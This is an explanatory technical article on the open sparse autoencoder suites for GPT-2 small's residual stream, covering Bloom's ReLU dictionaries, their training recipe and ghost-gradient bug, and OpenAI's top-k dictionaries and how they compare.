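# Open sparse autoencoders for every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 small

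## GPT-2 small, its residual stream and sparse autoencoders

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters, very few by today's standards. Given text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It is a standard model for research in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

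Much recent work on GPT-2 small relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained separately, that rewrites the numbers inside a model as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the names of presidents or words of apology. In February 2024, Bloom released twelve sparse autoencoders for the model, one for each layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues released OpenAI's suite for the same model in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The website Neuronpedia publishes pages of evidence, called dashboards, about the learned directions.

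Bloom wrote that the dictionaries had yet to receive an extensive analysis, and did not claim that they were a layer-by-layer inventory of what GPT-2 small represents. How close they come to one depends on what such an inventory would have to contain and on some facts about the model.

Bloom chose GPT-2 small because so many people had already studied it, and called it a "prototypical object of study". Guides and tools made for the model give others more reason to use it. A beginner's guide, *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, has the reader load GPT-2 small in its first lines of code, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes Bloom's dictionaries as the de facto reference release for the model. A small model also takes little compute to run, so one person can repeat an experiment on every layer, but the results may not carry over to larger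 models. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy when the number of active directions is held fixed.

### The residual stream and where to read it

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) summarizes the architecture. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one learned vector for the token and another for its position in the text. Twelve blocks, numbered 0 to 11, then process it. Each block has an attention part, whose 12 heads bring in information from earlier tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position alone. The MLP expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 768.

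Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update from a normalised copy, and the model adds that update to what was there before:

$$x_{\text{out}} = x + \text{SubLayer}(\text{LN}(x))$$

After block 11 the model normalises the vector once more and converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

The running vector is the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. Because updates accumulate, a late block can use what an early block wrote. *Talking Heads* describes a case in GPT-2 where layers write into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read from them. Bloom put the dictionaries on the stream because at any depth it holds the sum of all previous output, so a series of dictionaries might show how later features grow out of earlier ones.

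The residual stream can be read at three places in a block: before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. Most releases still call these hook_resid_pre, hook_resid_mid and hook_resid_post, the names listed in *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, from the documentation of the widely used TransformerLens library. Bloom's dictionaries read the stream before attention; for example, Neuronpedia's entry for layer 5 gives the input of block 5. OpenAI's suite has dictionaries for the other two places. Neuronpedia lists a set that reads between attention and the MLP, and *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the set that reads the output of each block.

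The labels can mislead because Bloom's dictionaries are numbered by the block whose input they read, and OpenAI's block-output dictionaries by the block whose output they read. The output of block 6 is the same vector as the input of block 7, so Bloom's dictionary 7 and OpenAI's block-output dictionary 6 describe the same activations, while the two dictionaries labelled 7 are one block apart. Bloom's dictionary 0 reads the stream before any block has run, when it contains only the token and position embeddings. Counting each distinct vector once, the residual stream of GPT-2 small can be read at 25 points: 13 before, between and after the blocks, and 12 inside them.

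### Superposition

The easiest inventory would list units that the model already has, such as the 768 coordinates of the residual stream or the 3,072 hidden units, usually called neurons, in each MLP. Training a second network therefore needs a justification.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tests whether the stream's individual coordinates are special. Every part of a transformer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match changes the coordinates but not the function the model computes. (Layer normalisation breaks this symmetry slightly.) In theory, then, a coordinate has no more reason to mean something than any other direction. But in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates, the paper reports 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer that reached extreme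 values. These few dozen outliers don't provide a set of meaningful units for describing the stream, and appear to be a side effect of training. Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against limited numerical precision, and suspected Adam, the training algorithm, but did not prove it.

The other argument is that a model may have use for far more than 768 properties of text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network also stored the others, in directions that were not all at right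 angles. Each active feature then looked like a faint activation of its neighbours, and a nonlinear threshold filtered out most of this interference. The paper calls this arrangement superposition. It can make a single neuron respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) examines how many features can be active at once before they can no longer be reliably recovered, using a simplified model in which each feature is either on or off. With *d* dimensions and *n* well-spread directions, a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold recovers exactly which features are on, up to the order of √*d* active features in the worst case, or *d*/log *n* when features switch on at random. For *d* = 768 and *n* = 24,576, the size of Bloom's dictionary, these limits are about 28 and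 76. The figures ignore constant factors, and GPT-2 small differs from the simplified model, but they suggest that it is reasonable to look for a few dozen active features out of tens of thousands.

The case against using neurons as units of analysis is weaker now than when Bloom and OpenAI trained their dictionaries. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. He estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Other evidence supports the case against neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained an ordinary MLP to imitate one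 with known, readable units, and found that each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 of those units. In GPT-2 small itself, *Darkness Visible* (2026) interpreted 27 neurons of the last MLP as a routing program but could not interpret some 3,040 others.

This dispute matters less for the residual stream than it might seem to. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a hidden unit of an MLP, after the nonlinear function. The residual stream has no such units, so anyone describing its contents must choose directions, and a sparse autoencoder is one way to choose them.

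### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

The basic version, which Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, comes down to two equations:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(E(x - c) + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset *c* from a residual-stream vector *x* and uses a matrix *E* of encoder weights to compute *n* numbers, the entries of *z*. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so the bias *b* sets a threshold for each entry. The second equation is the decoder, which builds the reconstruction *x̂* from those *n* numbers with a matrix *D* of decoder weights and then adds *c* back.

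Each of the *n* entries is a latent. A latent has a row of encoder weights, which determine when it fires and how strongly, and a column of decoder weights, its decoder direction, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction. Written out, with *d<sub>i</sub>* for the direction of latent *i*:

$$\hat{x} = c + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n$$

The number *n* is the width of the dictionary. Nearly all the *z<sub>i</sub>* should be zero on any one token, and L0 is the average number that are nonzero. Bloom's dictionaries have a width of 24,576, which is 32 times the width of the residual stream (768). L0 is highest in layer 9, at about 71, so a typical token there activates roughly 0.3% of the latents. Each dictionary has about 38 million parameters, and the twelve together have more than three times as many as GPT-2 small.

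Training balances keeping *x̂* close to *x* against keeping few latents active. To limit the number of active latents, Bloom used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the latent values, and OpenAI used a top-k rule, which keeps only the *k* largest latents on each token. Without such a penalty or limit, the problem has no unique solution, because 24,576 directions in a 768-dimensional space can combine to give the same vector in infinitely many ways.

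Two dimensions and three directions are enough to see this. Let the decoder directions be

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

all of length 1, and set the offset to zero. The activation to explain is *x* = (1.2, 1.6). One exact answer uses two latents, 1.2*d*<sub>1</sub> + 1.6*d*<sub>2</sub>. Another uses one, 2*d*<sub>3</sub>. There are also mixtures: for any *s* between 0 and 2, giving *d*<sub>3</sub> the coefficient *s* and the other two 1.2 − 0.6*s* and 1.6 − 0.8*s* reproduces *x* perfectly.

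Reconstruction error is zero in every case, so the solutions differ only in their penalty. The coefficients sum to 2.8 − 0.4*s*, which falls from 2.8 for the two-latent answer to 2 for the single latent. This is the lowest possible sum, because coefficients on directions of length 1 never sum to less than the length of the vector they build, and *x* has length 2. A top-k rule with *k* = 1 also gives the single-latent answer, because *d*<sub>3</sub> alone leaves no error, while *d*<sub>2</sub> alone leaves a squared error of 1.44 and *d*<sub>1</sub> alone 2.56.

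The encoder still has to find that answer in a single step. If its weights were copies of the decoder directions and it had no thresholds, the three latents would take the values 1.2, 1.6 and 2. All three would fire, and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), twice the right size. Setting the thresholds of the first two latents at 1.6 stops them from firing here, but it also stops the first latent from firing on a weak input such as (1, 0), where *d*<sub>1</sub> is the right answer. Training adjusts the encoder weights and thresholds to make such mistakes rare, but does not eliminate them.

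The sparse answer may also be wrong. If *d*<sub>1</sub> stood for French text and *d*<sub>2</sub> for a question, GPT-2 small might handle the two separately. But if French questions were common and always mixed the two in these proportions, the penalty would still favour a single "French question" latent. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example of a different error. They place red, green and blue at equal angles in a plane, where a dark red and a medium salmon, which contains all three colours, land on the same point. A sparse reading always returns dark red, even when the colour was salmon. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, but would reveal no structure.

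### What a feature inventory would require

The words "latent" and "feature" should not be used interchangeably. A latent is an entry that the autoencoder learned, while a feature is a property that the model represents. Whether a given latent matches a feature is always an open question. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any.

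They thought a full list of features would be valuable because it would support claims about absence, for instance that no feature related to deception takes part in a particular computation. A partial list can't support such claims. The dictionaries of GPT-2 small would have to meet six conditions to serve as a full list, and the evidence on each follows.

1. The dictionary covers what the activations carry. Whatever *x̂* leaves out of *x* is missing from the list, and the missing part could matter to the model more than its size suggests. There is also an assumption underneath, that the activation is a sum of features in the first place. A property can be readable from a vector without the whole vector being a sum of such properties.

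2. Its entries are live and selective. A latent that never fires describes nothing, and one that fires on a large share of tokens says little about any of them.

3. Each entry has an explanation, one good enough to predict where the latent will fire and where it will stay silent. A label that merely suits the strongest examples is not enough.

4. Each feature counts once. Bloom's twelve dictionaries hold 294,912 latents between them, but the stream carries information forward from block to block, so the same feature may turn up in several. Bloom suggested the search for such duplicates as a project for other researchers.

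5. Each entry is one unit, neither a blend of separate features, like the French question, nor a fragment of a larger one. If a wider dictionary or a second training run divides the same activations differently, it is hard to say which division belongs to the model.

6. The model uses it. An autoencoder learns from activations alone and would pick up any regularity in them, including ones that no later block reads. *Sparse Transformer* puts the worry in general terms: in an ordinary model, nobody can check whether the learned features are genuine units of computation or artefacts of the method that found them.

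## The community ReLU dictionaries

Bloom trained the twelve dictionaries in the winter of 2023–24 as a participant in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, a mentoring scheme for AI safety researchers. The training recipe influences which directions the dictionaries contain and how strongly their latents fire, so it affects any inventory built on them. Much of the recipe followed advice from Anthropic that the company soon set aside, and one part of the code did not work as intended.

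### Bloom's recipe

Bloom trained the dictionaries on activations that GPT-2 small produced when run on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages similar to the text OpenAI used to train the model. For each dictionary, Bloom ran the model on passages of 128 tokens and recorded the residual stream at the input of one block. The activations went into a buffer of about 500,000. Whenever training had used half, the code refilled and shuffled the buffer so that each training step drew on many different passages. Bloom trained each dictionary on 300 million tokens, less than one pass through OpenWebText, and used no activation twice.

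All twelve dictionaries use an L1 coefficient of 8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> and a learning rate of 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, according to *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, Bloom's model card. *MATS SAE Training*, the README of the training code, gives an example configuration with the same coefficient and learning rate but twice the width. The example processes 4,096 activations per step, so 300 million tokens would take about 73,000 steps. Bloom reported that each dictionary took about three hours to train.

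Bloom's dictionaries work poorly beyond the 128-token length of their training passages. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens and has a separate learned vector for each position, so Bloom's training data never included the vectors for positions after the 128th. A researcher commenting on Bloom's release post tried to reproduce the published figures for layers 1 and 7 and at first got much worse results. Logan Riggs traced this to the researcher's longer passages, on which the reconstructions deteriorated markedly after 128 tokens. On 128-token passages, the researcher's results matched Bloom's. The researcher's own dictionary for a small Pythia model, which encodes position differently, was also trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, but its reconstructions did not deteriorate in this way.

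Bloom later re-uploaded the weights as *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, under the MIT licence, so that people could load them without the original code. Bloom counts twelve dictionaries in the post and model card, but *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the online report on the training, lists 13 runs. The extra run may have produced a thirteenth dictionary, for the final output of block 11, but Bloom doesn't mention one in either place.

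### The loss and L1 shrinkage

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the offset to reduce a loss. Leaving aside an extra term for dead latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, with coefficient *λ*. Recipes of this kind also fix every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise the network could avoid most of the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making a direction ten times longer and the latent's value ten times smaller.

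The penalty is there to switch unnecessary latents off, but it also weakens the ones that ought to fire. Take the vector (1.2, 1.6) from the earlier example, which has length 2 and lies exactly along *d*<sub>3</sub>. If latent 3 alone fires, with value *z*, the loss is

$$(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Its derivative, −2(2 − *z*) + *λ*, is zero when

$$z = 2 - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With *λ* = 0.4, the best value is 1.8. Lowering the value from 2 to 1.8 adds 0.04 to the squared error but cuts the penalty by 0.08. The dictionary's direction is correct, but its reconstruction is 10% too short. In general, a feature of strength *g* gets the value *g* − *λ*/2, and a feature weaker than *λ*/2 gets 0. Researchers call this shrinkage or feature suppression.

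Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result and measured the effect in Pythia-70m, a model smaller than GPT-2 small. In every layer but the last, reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. To correct this, they froze the encoder so that the same latents would fire on the same tokens, then retrained the decoder, along with a scaling factor for each latent, without the penalty. The squared error fell by about 9%. Replacing the true activations with reconstructions raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The correction removed 24% of that rise, and the scaling factors alone removed 16%. Shrinkage therefore caused some of the damage in Pythia-70m, but most of it had other causes. According to the one-latent derivation, shrinkage also doesn't depend on how often a latent fires, but in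 the experiment frequent latents needed more correction than rare ones.

Bloom's recipe has no such correction, so the latent values in the suite probably understate how strongly each direction is present. This is hard to avoid by changing the penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 describes a penalty that levels off for strongly active latents and so does not push them to shrink. It improved the trade-off between sparsity and the model's performance, often by a wide margin. But it also produced many more latents that fired very often, some on over 10% of tokens, and the latents were much harder to interpret. The team could not fix this and set the method aside.

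### One coefficient for twelve layers

Bloom used the same *λ* at every depth, although the activations get longer as blocks add their outputs to the stream. L0 also rises with depth, from about 12 in layer 0 to its peak in layer 9. Georg Lang suggested to Bloom that the fixed coefficient could explain this rise. If every activation doubles in length, the squared error becomes four times as large but the L1 penalty only doubles, so sparsity counts for less in the total loss. In the one-latent case with *λ* = 0.4, every feature loses 0.2, which is 10% of a feature of strength 2 but only 1% of a feature of strength 20. The threshold below which a feature gets no value also stays at 0.2, and more features exceed it in a longer activation.

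That argument holds for the plain squared error, but Bloom's code rescaled the error before adding the penalty. One commenter on the post quoted the line that does it, a division by *N*, the length of the activation after subtracting an average activation. The code also averaged over the 768 coordinates instead of summing them. With both changes the loss becomes

$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{768\,N} + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n)$$

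and the same derivation gives *z* = *g* − 384*λN*. For Bloom's coefficient, 384*λ* is about 0.03. Each latent then loses about 3% of *N* whatever the layer, and the pressure for sparsity does not weaken with depth. Another commenter described the division as one by the variance, which grows with the square of *N*. In that case the pressure would become stronger in later layers, the opposite of what Lang proposed.

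Another set of dictionaries also provides evidence against Lang's explanation. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) rescaled all activations of GPT-2 small to the same length before training. The dictionaries' L0 still rose with depth, from about 7 at the input of block 0 to about 115 at the input of block 10, so differences in length cannot have caused the rise. Bloom's training report mentions another possibility, that more features are present in later layers. If so, the dictionaries for those layers may need to be wider.

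### Keeping latents alive

ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. If a latent's input to ReLU is negative on every token, small changes to its encoder weights don't affect the loss, so training doesn't update those weights and the latent stays dead. *A note on ghost grads* attributes dead latents to the L1 penalty, which pushes latent values down. Weakening the penalty keeps more latents alive but encourages dense ones, which fire on a large share of tokens. Bloom counted a latent as too dense if it fired on more than one token in 100, and recommended three techniques for avoiding both dead and dense latents.

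A learning-rate warm-up keeps the first training steps small, so a latent is less likely to die before it learns a useful direction. In the README's example, the learning rate rises for 5,000 steps, about 7% of training, and then stays constant. Arthur Conmy, one of Bloom's mentors, had found that a warm-up kept latents alive early in training. Bloom also saw a fairly large difference, but did not test the warm-up separately from the other changes.

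The starting value of the offset *c* matters too. If the offset doesn't capture what all activations have in common, some latents may have to fire on nearly every token to supply it. Bloom initialized *c* to an estimate of the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme values affect it less than they affect the mean. On a line, for example, the points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 have a mean of 20 but a median of 3. In some of Bloom's dictionaries, the trained offset was closer to the geometric median than to the mean, although Bloom thought the mean might have been just as good a starting point.

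The most elaborate technique was ghost gradients, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 had introduced only weeks before. Until then Bloom had relied on resampling, which resets dead latents a few times during training. Each reset made the loss jump, and training needed time to recover. Ghost gradients instead add a term to the loss that pushes dead latents towards whatever the dictionary is failing to reconstruct:

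1. Run the dictionary as usual and compute the error *x* − *x̂*.
2. Select the dead latents. Anthropic's threshold was 2 million tokens without firing. Bloom's was 5,000 training steps, or about 20 million tokens at 4,096 per step.
3. Compute values for the dead latents only, with an exponential function in place of ReLU.
4. Add up their decoder directions, weighted by these values, and scale the sum to half the length of the error.
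5. Take the squared distance between the scaled sum and the error, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total. Training treats both scaling factors as constants.

The exponential allows a dead latent to recover because it is always positive and increasing, so a change in the encoder weights always changes the result. Because the scaled sum is shorter than the error it should match, training tends to raise the inputs of the dead latents until they fire again. Meanwhile, their decoder directions turn towards the error.

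Bloom's code applied the exponential to the output of ReLU, so every dead latent got the value 1, whatever its input. For an input of −2, the exponential alone would give about 0.14, with a slope of about 0.14. But ReLU first turned the input into 0, and *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1. The slope was 0 because ReLU is flat for negative inputs. The extra term could still change decoder directions, but it could not do its main job because it could not change the encoder weights, which determine whether a latent fires.

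A reader noticed the mistake within a day of the release. Bloom was surprised that the dictionaries had turned out well, and ran ablations, which change one part of a method to see what it contributes. Bloom concluded that ghost gradients had not worked as intended but that the dictionaries were still quite good. Later layers had few dead latents because the dictionaries were smaller. Bloom had reduced the width from about 50,000 to about 25,000 latents just when ghost gradients seemed to start working, and the smaller width had hidden the bug. A correct version reduced the number of dead latents further. The released suite came from the faulty code, and in some early layers about a fifth of its latents are dead.

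The bug also changes the explanation for the faster training, which Bloom had attributed partly to ghost gradients. The earlier dictionaries, with about 50,000 latents and trained on a billion tokens each, took 20 hours. The newer ones took three hours, which is 6.7 times faster, as expected with half as many latents and three tenths of the tokens if training time is proportional to both. Ghost gradients by themselves slow training down. In *Jbloom's workspace*, Bloom's log of a later experiment, two layer 3 runs differ only in whether ghost gradients were on. The run without them took 85 minutes and the run with them took 130.

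Others also had trouble with ghost gradients. *A note on ghost grads* reports that some implementations wrongly added the offset *c* to the output of the dead latents. Anthropic's own code had a bug that marked all latents as dead at the start of training, and removing the bug made the training loss worse. By February 2024 Anthropic had seen large gains from ghost gradients in one-layer models but little difference in larger ones. In March it wrote that several of its earlier improvements, including ghost gradients, no longer helped much after other changes to its training. A later Anthropic recipe used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training without them. It raised the L1 coefficient gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. The example in *Training SAEs*, Decode Research's guide to the library that grew out of Bloom's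 code, now uses the same kind of L1 warm-up and passages of 256 tokens.

### Other suites, and what later work uses

Two other sets of ReLU dictionaries cover every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The Hugging Face user jacobcd52 released one set for the input of each block, like Bloom's, and trained each dictionary on a billion tokens with code by Neel Nanda. The release also includes dictionaries for the output of each MLP.

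Ge and colleagues trained 24 residual-stream dictionaries, one before attention and one before the MLP in each block. They kept Bloom's width, learning rate, L1 coefficient and ghost gradients, but trained on a billion tokens in 256-token passages. Each dictionary took 20 hours on an A100 GPU. They left out the offset *c* to make it easier to trace how latents in one layer contribute to latents in another.

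After training, Ge and colleagues removed latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million, latents whose value never reached 1, and latents whose decoder direction was shorter than 0.99. They took a shorter direction as a sign that the latent was of little use, because training pushes useful latents towards the maximum length, which their recipe set at 1. A longer direction lets a latent make the same contribution with a smaller value, and so with less penalty. They then applied Wright and Sharkey's correction for shrinkage.

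| Suite | Residual-stream reading points | Width | Training tokens per dictionary | Context length | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 12, the input of each block | 24,576 | 300 million | 128 | Weights on Hugging Face, dashboards on Neuronpedia |
| jacobcd52 | 12, the input of each block | Given in each file name | 1 billion | Not stated | Weights on Hugging Face |
| Ge and colleagues | 24, before attention and before the MLP | 24,576 before pruning | 1 billion | 256 | Recipe and statistics in the paper |

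Bloom's suite became the usual choice, probably in large part because it was easy to access, although Ge and colleagues' dictionaries cover more places in the model, were trained on more text and longer passages, and correct for shrinkage. Soon after the release of Bloom's suite, the developer of Neuronpedia put more than 3,000 latents from each layer on the site and named the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". Neuronpedia still uses the name, and lists the dictionary for the input of block 6 as *6-RES-JB*.

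Researchers were still using the suite in 2026. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) runs all its experiments on that block-6 dictionary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses the block-8 dictionary to look for latents that fire when GPT-2 small fails at a simple language task. The paper chooses that layer partly because Neuronpedia's coverage of it was especially thorough.

Other recent work uses OpenAI's dictionaries. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* studies three models, and for GPT-2 small it uses OpenAI's set with about 32,000 latents per layer. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) evaluates 96 dictionaries from repositories that carry Bloom's user name and the label "OAI-v5". These are OpenAI's dictionaries in a converted format, not part of Bloom's suite. The paper describes them as ReLU dictionaries, but OpenAI trained them with the top-k rule.

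## OpenAI's top-k dictionaries

OpenAI's suite is larger than Bloom's and was trained differently. Gao and colleagues dropped the L1 penalty, which shrinks activations, and set the number of active latents directly. Most of their published experiments on GPT-2 small concern layer 8, so there is much more evidence for the method at that layer than at the other eleven.

### What OpenAI released

The release has dictionaries of two widths, 32,768 and 131,072 latents, for four places in each of the 12 blocks. That makes 96 in all. Two of the places are on the residual stream, after attention and after the MLP. The other two are the vectors that attention and the MLP add to the stream. OpenAI's repository gives its own names for these places, with the TransformerLens equivalents:

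| Activations | OpenAI's name | TransformerLens name |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | resid_delta_attn | hook_attn_out |
| Residual stream after attention | resid_post_attn | hook_resid_mid |
| MLP output | resid_delta_mlp | hook_mlp_out |
| Residual stream after the MLP | resid_post_mlp | hook_resid_post |

The residual-stream dictionaries cover 24 of the 25 points where the stream can be read. They omit the input of block 0, which Bloom's dictionary 0 covers. The attention and MLP dictionaries describe what one part of a block adds, so they can't replace a dictionary of what the stream holds at that point.

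OpenAI had already released a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small in December 2023. Neuronpedia lists that set as gpt2sm-oai-2023 and the top-k suite as gpt2sm-oai-2024. The top-k suite is also labeled "v5" in its file names.

In the narrower dictionaries, *k* is 32. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* gives this value for the block-output set, and Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, measured an L0 of 32 on the layer 6 dictionary. For the wider dictionaries, Neuronpedia's configuration page lists the top-k rule but not the value of *k*. It is very probably also 32, since Gao and colleagues describe an experiment on a GPT-2 small dictionary with 131,072 latents and *k* = 32. They found a latent for profanity in that dictionary, and forcing it to negative values made the model's text less profane.

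The configuration files may explain why *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* wrongly labels the converted copies as ReLU dictionaries. Neuronpedia's page lists the architecture as "standard" and the activation function as "topk". OpenAI's code applies a ReLU after the top-k step to guarantee that no latent is negative, but Gao and colleagues found that this made no visible difference to training, because the *k* largest values are almost always positive. Any average for ReLU dictionaries that includes these copies mixes two activation functions.

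### Training with a top-k rule

The recipe subtracts the mean of each activation's 768 coordinates and rescales the result to length 1 before passing it to the dictionary. This gives all tokens equal weight in the training loss. Otherwise the first token of each passage would dominate, because in most layers of GPT-2 small its activation is more than ten times as long as the others. The dictionary therefore learns only about the direction of an activation. To put a reconstruction back into the model, a user has to restore the original mean and length, and OpenAI's loading example passes both from the encoder to the decoder.

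The encoder then computes a value for every latent and keeps the *k* largest:

$$z = \text{TopK}(E(x - c))$$

The decoder is the same as in a ReLU dictionary, and the main loss is just the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², so there is no coefficient *λ* to tune and no penalty that shrinks the active latents.

To see how the selection differs, suppose four latents have the encoder outputs below on two tokens. The ReLU dictionary has a bias of −0.5 for every latent, and the top-k dictionary has *k* = 2.

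| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A: encoder output | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| After ReLU | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| After top-k | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Token B: encoder output | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| After ReLU | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After top-k | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

With ReLU, three latents fire on token A and one on token B, each reduced by 0.5. With top-k, two latents fire on each token, at full strength. Top-k acts like a threshold that changes from token to token. The threshold is between 2.0 and 2.5 on token A and between 0.2 and 0.3 on token B, so latent 3 is silent at 2.0 on token A but fires at 0.3 on token B.

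In a top-k dictionary, whether a latent fires depends on both its own input and how strongly the other latents respond, whereas in a ReLU dictionary it depends only on the latent's own input. A top-k latent can therefore be inactive even when its direction is present in the activation. An explanation of the latent could describe that direction correctly and still fail to predict where the latent fires.

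Latents can also die easily under the top-k rule. A latent outside the top *k* contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the main loss. Gao and colleagues adopted two countermeasures, without which up to 90% of latents died in a test on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents.

The encoder matrix starts as the transpose of the decoder matrix, up to a scaling factor, so each latent initially reads and writes the same direction. These directions can diverge during training. This initialization substantially reduced the reconstruction error. As in Bloom's recipe, the offset *c* starts at the geometric median of a sample of activations.

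The second is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which resembles ghost gradients. Training flags a latent as dead if it has not fired for, typically, 10 million tokens. On each token, it takes the error *e* = *x* − *x̂*, finds the *k*<sub>aux</sub> dead latents with the highest encoder outputs, and uses them to build a reconstruction *ê* of that error. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

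For GPT-2 small, *k*<sub>aux</sub> is 512 and *α* is typically 1/32. Unlike ghost gradients, AuxK uses the encoder outputs without an exponential, and only for the dead latents with the largest outputs. It adds about 10% to training compute, and Gao and colleagues found that it left almost no latents dead by the end.

The rest of the training recipe is close to earlier practice. Every decoder direction is rescaled to length 1 after each step. This is unnecessary without an L1 penalty, but it still lowered the error slightly. Most experiments used 131,072 tokens per step, compared with 4,096 in the example configuration for Bloom's code. For GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6. By that rule, a dictionary with 131,072 latents needs about 2.3 times as many tokens as one with 32,768.

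### How top-k compares with other rules at layer 8

Gao and colleagues chose layer 8, which is three quarters of the way through the model. They expected a layer near the end to contain many features, but wanted to avoid one already specialised for predicting the next token. Early dictionaries for the last layer had seemed qualitatively worse. They measured several properties layer by layer, with 32,768 latents and *k* = 32, but compared activation functions on GPT-2 small only at layer 8. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) later reports training eight GPT-2 small dictionaries of different widths, all on layer 8, and cites Gao and colleagues for the choice of layer.

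The comparison had three competitors:

- ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, as in Bloom's suite.
- Gated dictionaries, which decide which latents fire in one computation and set their values in another.
- ProLU dictionaries, which set values below a learned positive threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

Gao and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and penalty strengths for each kind of dictionary. They trained the ReLU dictionaries for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, and the other two kinds for six. Few latents were dead, so dead latents cannot explain the results.

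At a width of 32,768, top-k dictionaries reconstructed activations better than ReLU and ProLU dictionaries with the same L0, and about as well as Gated ones. Their advantage over ReLU grew with width at an L0 of 128. Top-k dictionaries did better still when judged by their effect on GPT-2 small's predictions. At a width of 131,072, they increased the model's loss least for a given L0. They also harmed its predictions least among dictionaries with equal squared error.

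Part of top-k's advantage over ReLU comes from avoiding shrinkage. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing the decoder and the set of latents the encoder activated, then searching for the positive latent values that gave the smallest squared error. If a dictionary shrinks its latents, these values should on average be higher than the encoder's. They were higher in ReLU dictionaries, while in top-k dictionaries the corrections were smaller and went up about as often as down.

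The correction noticeably improved both kinds of dictionary but closed only part of the gap between them. Because the corrected values are already optimal, the remaining gap must come from the decoder directions or from which latents fire. Top-k training therefore leads to a better selection of directions or active latents, at least for reconstruction. Rescaling the latents in Bloom's dictionaries could not make them equivalent to top-k ones.

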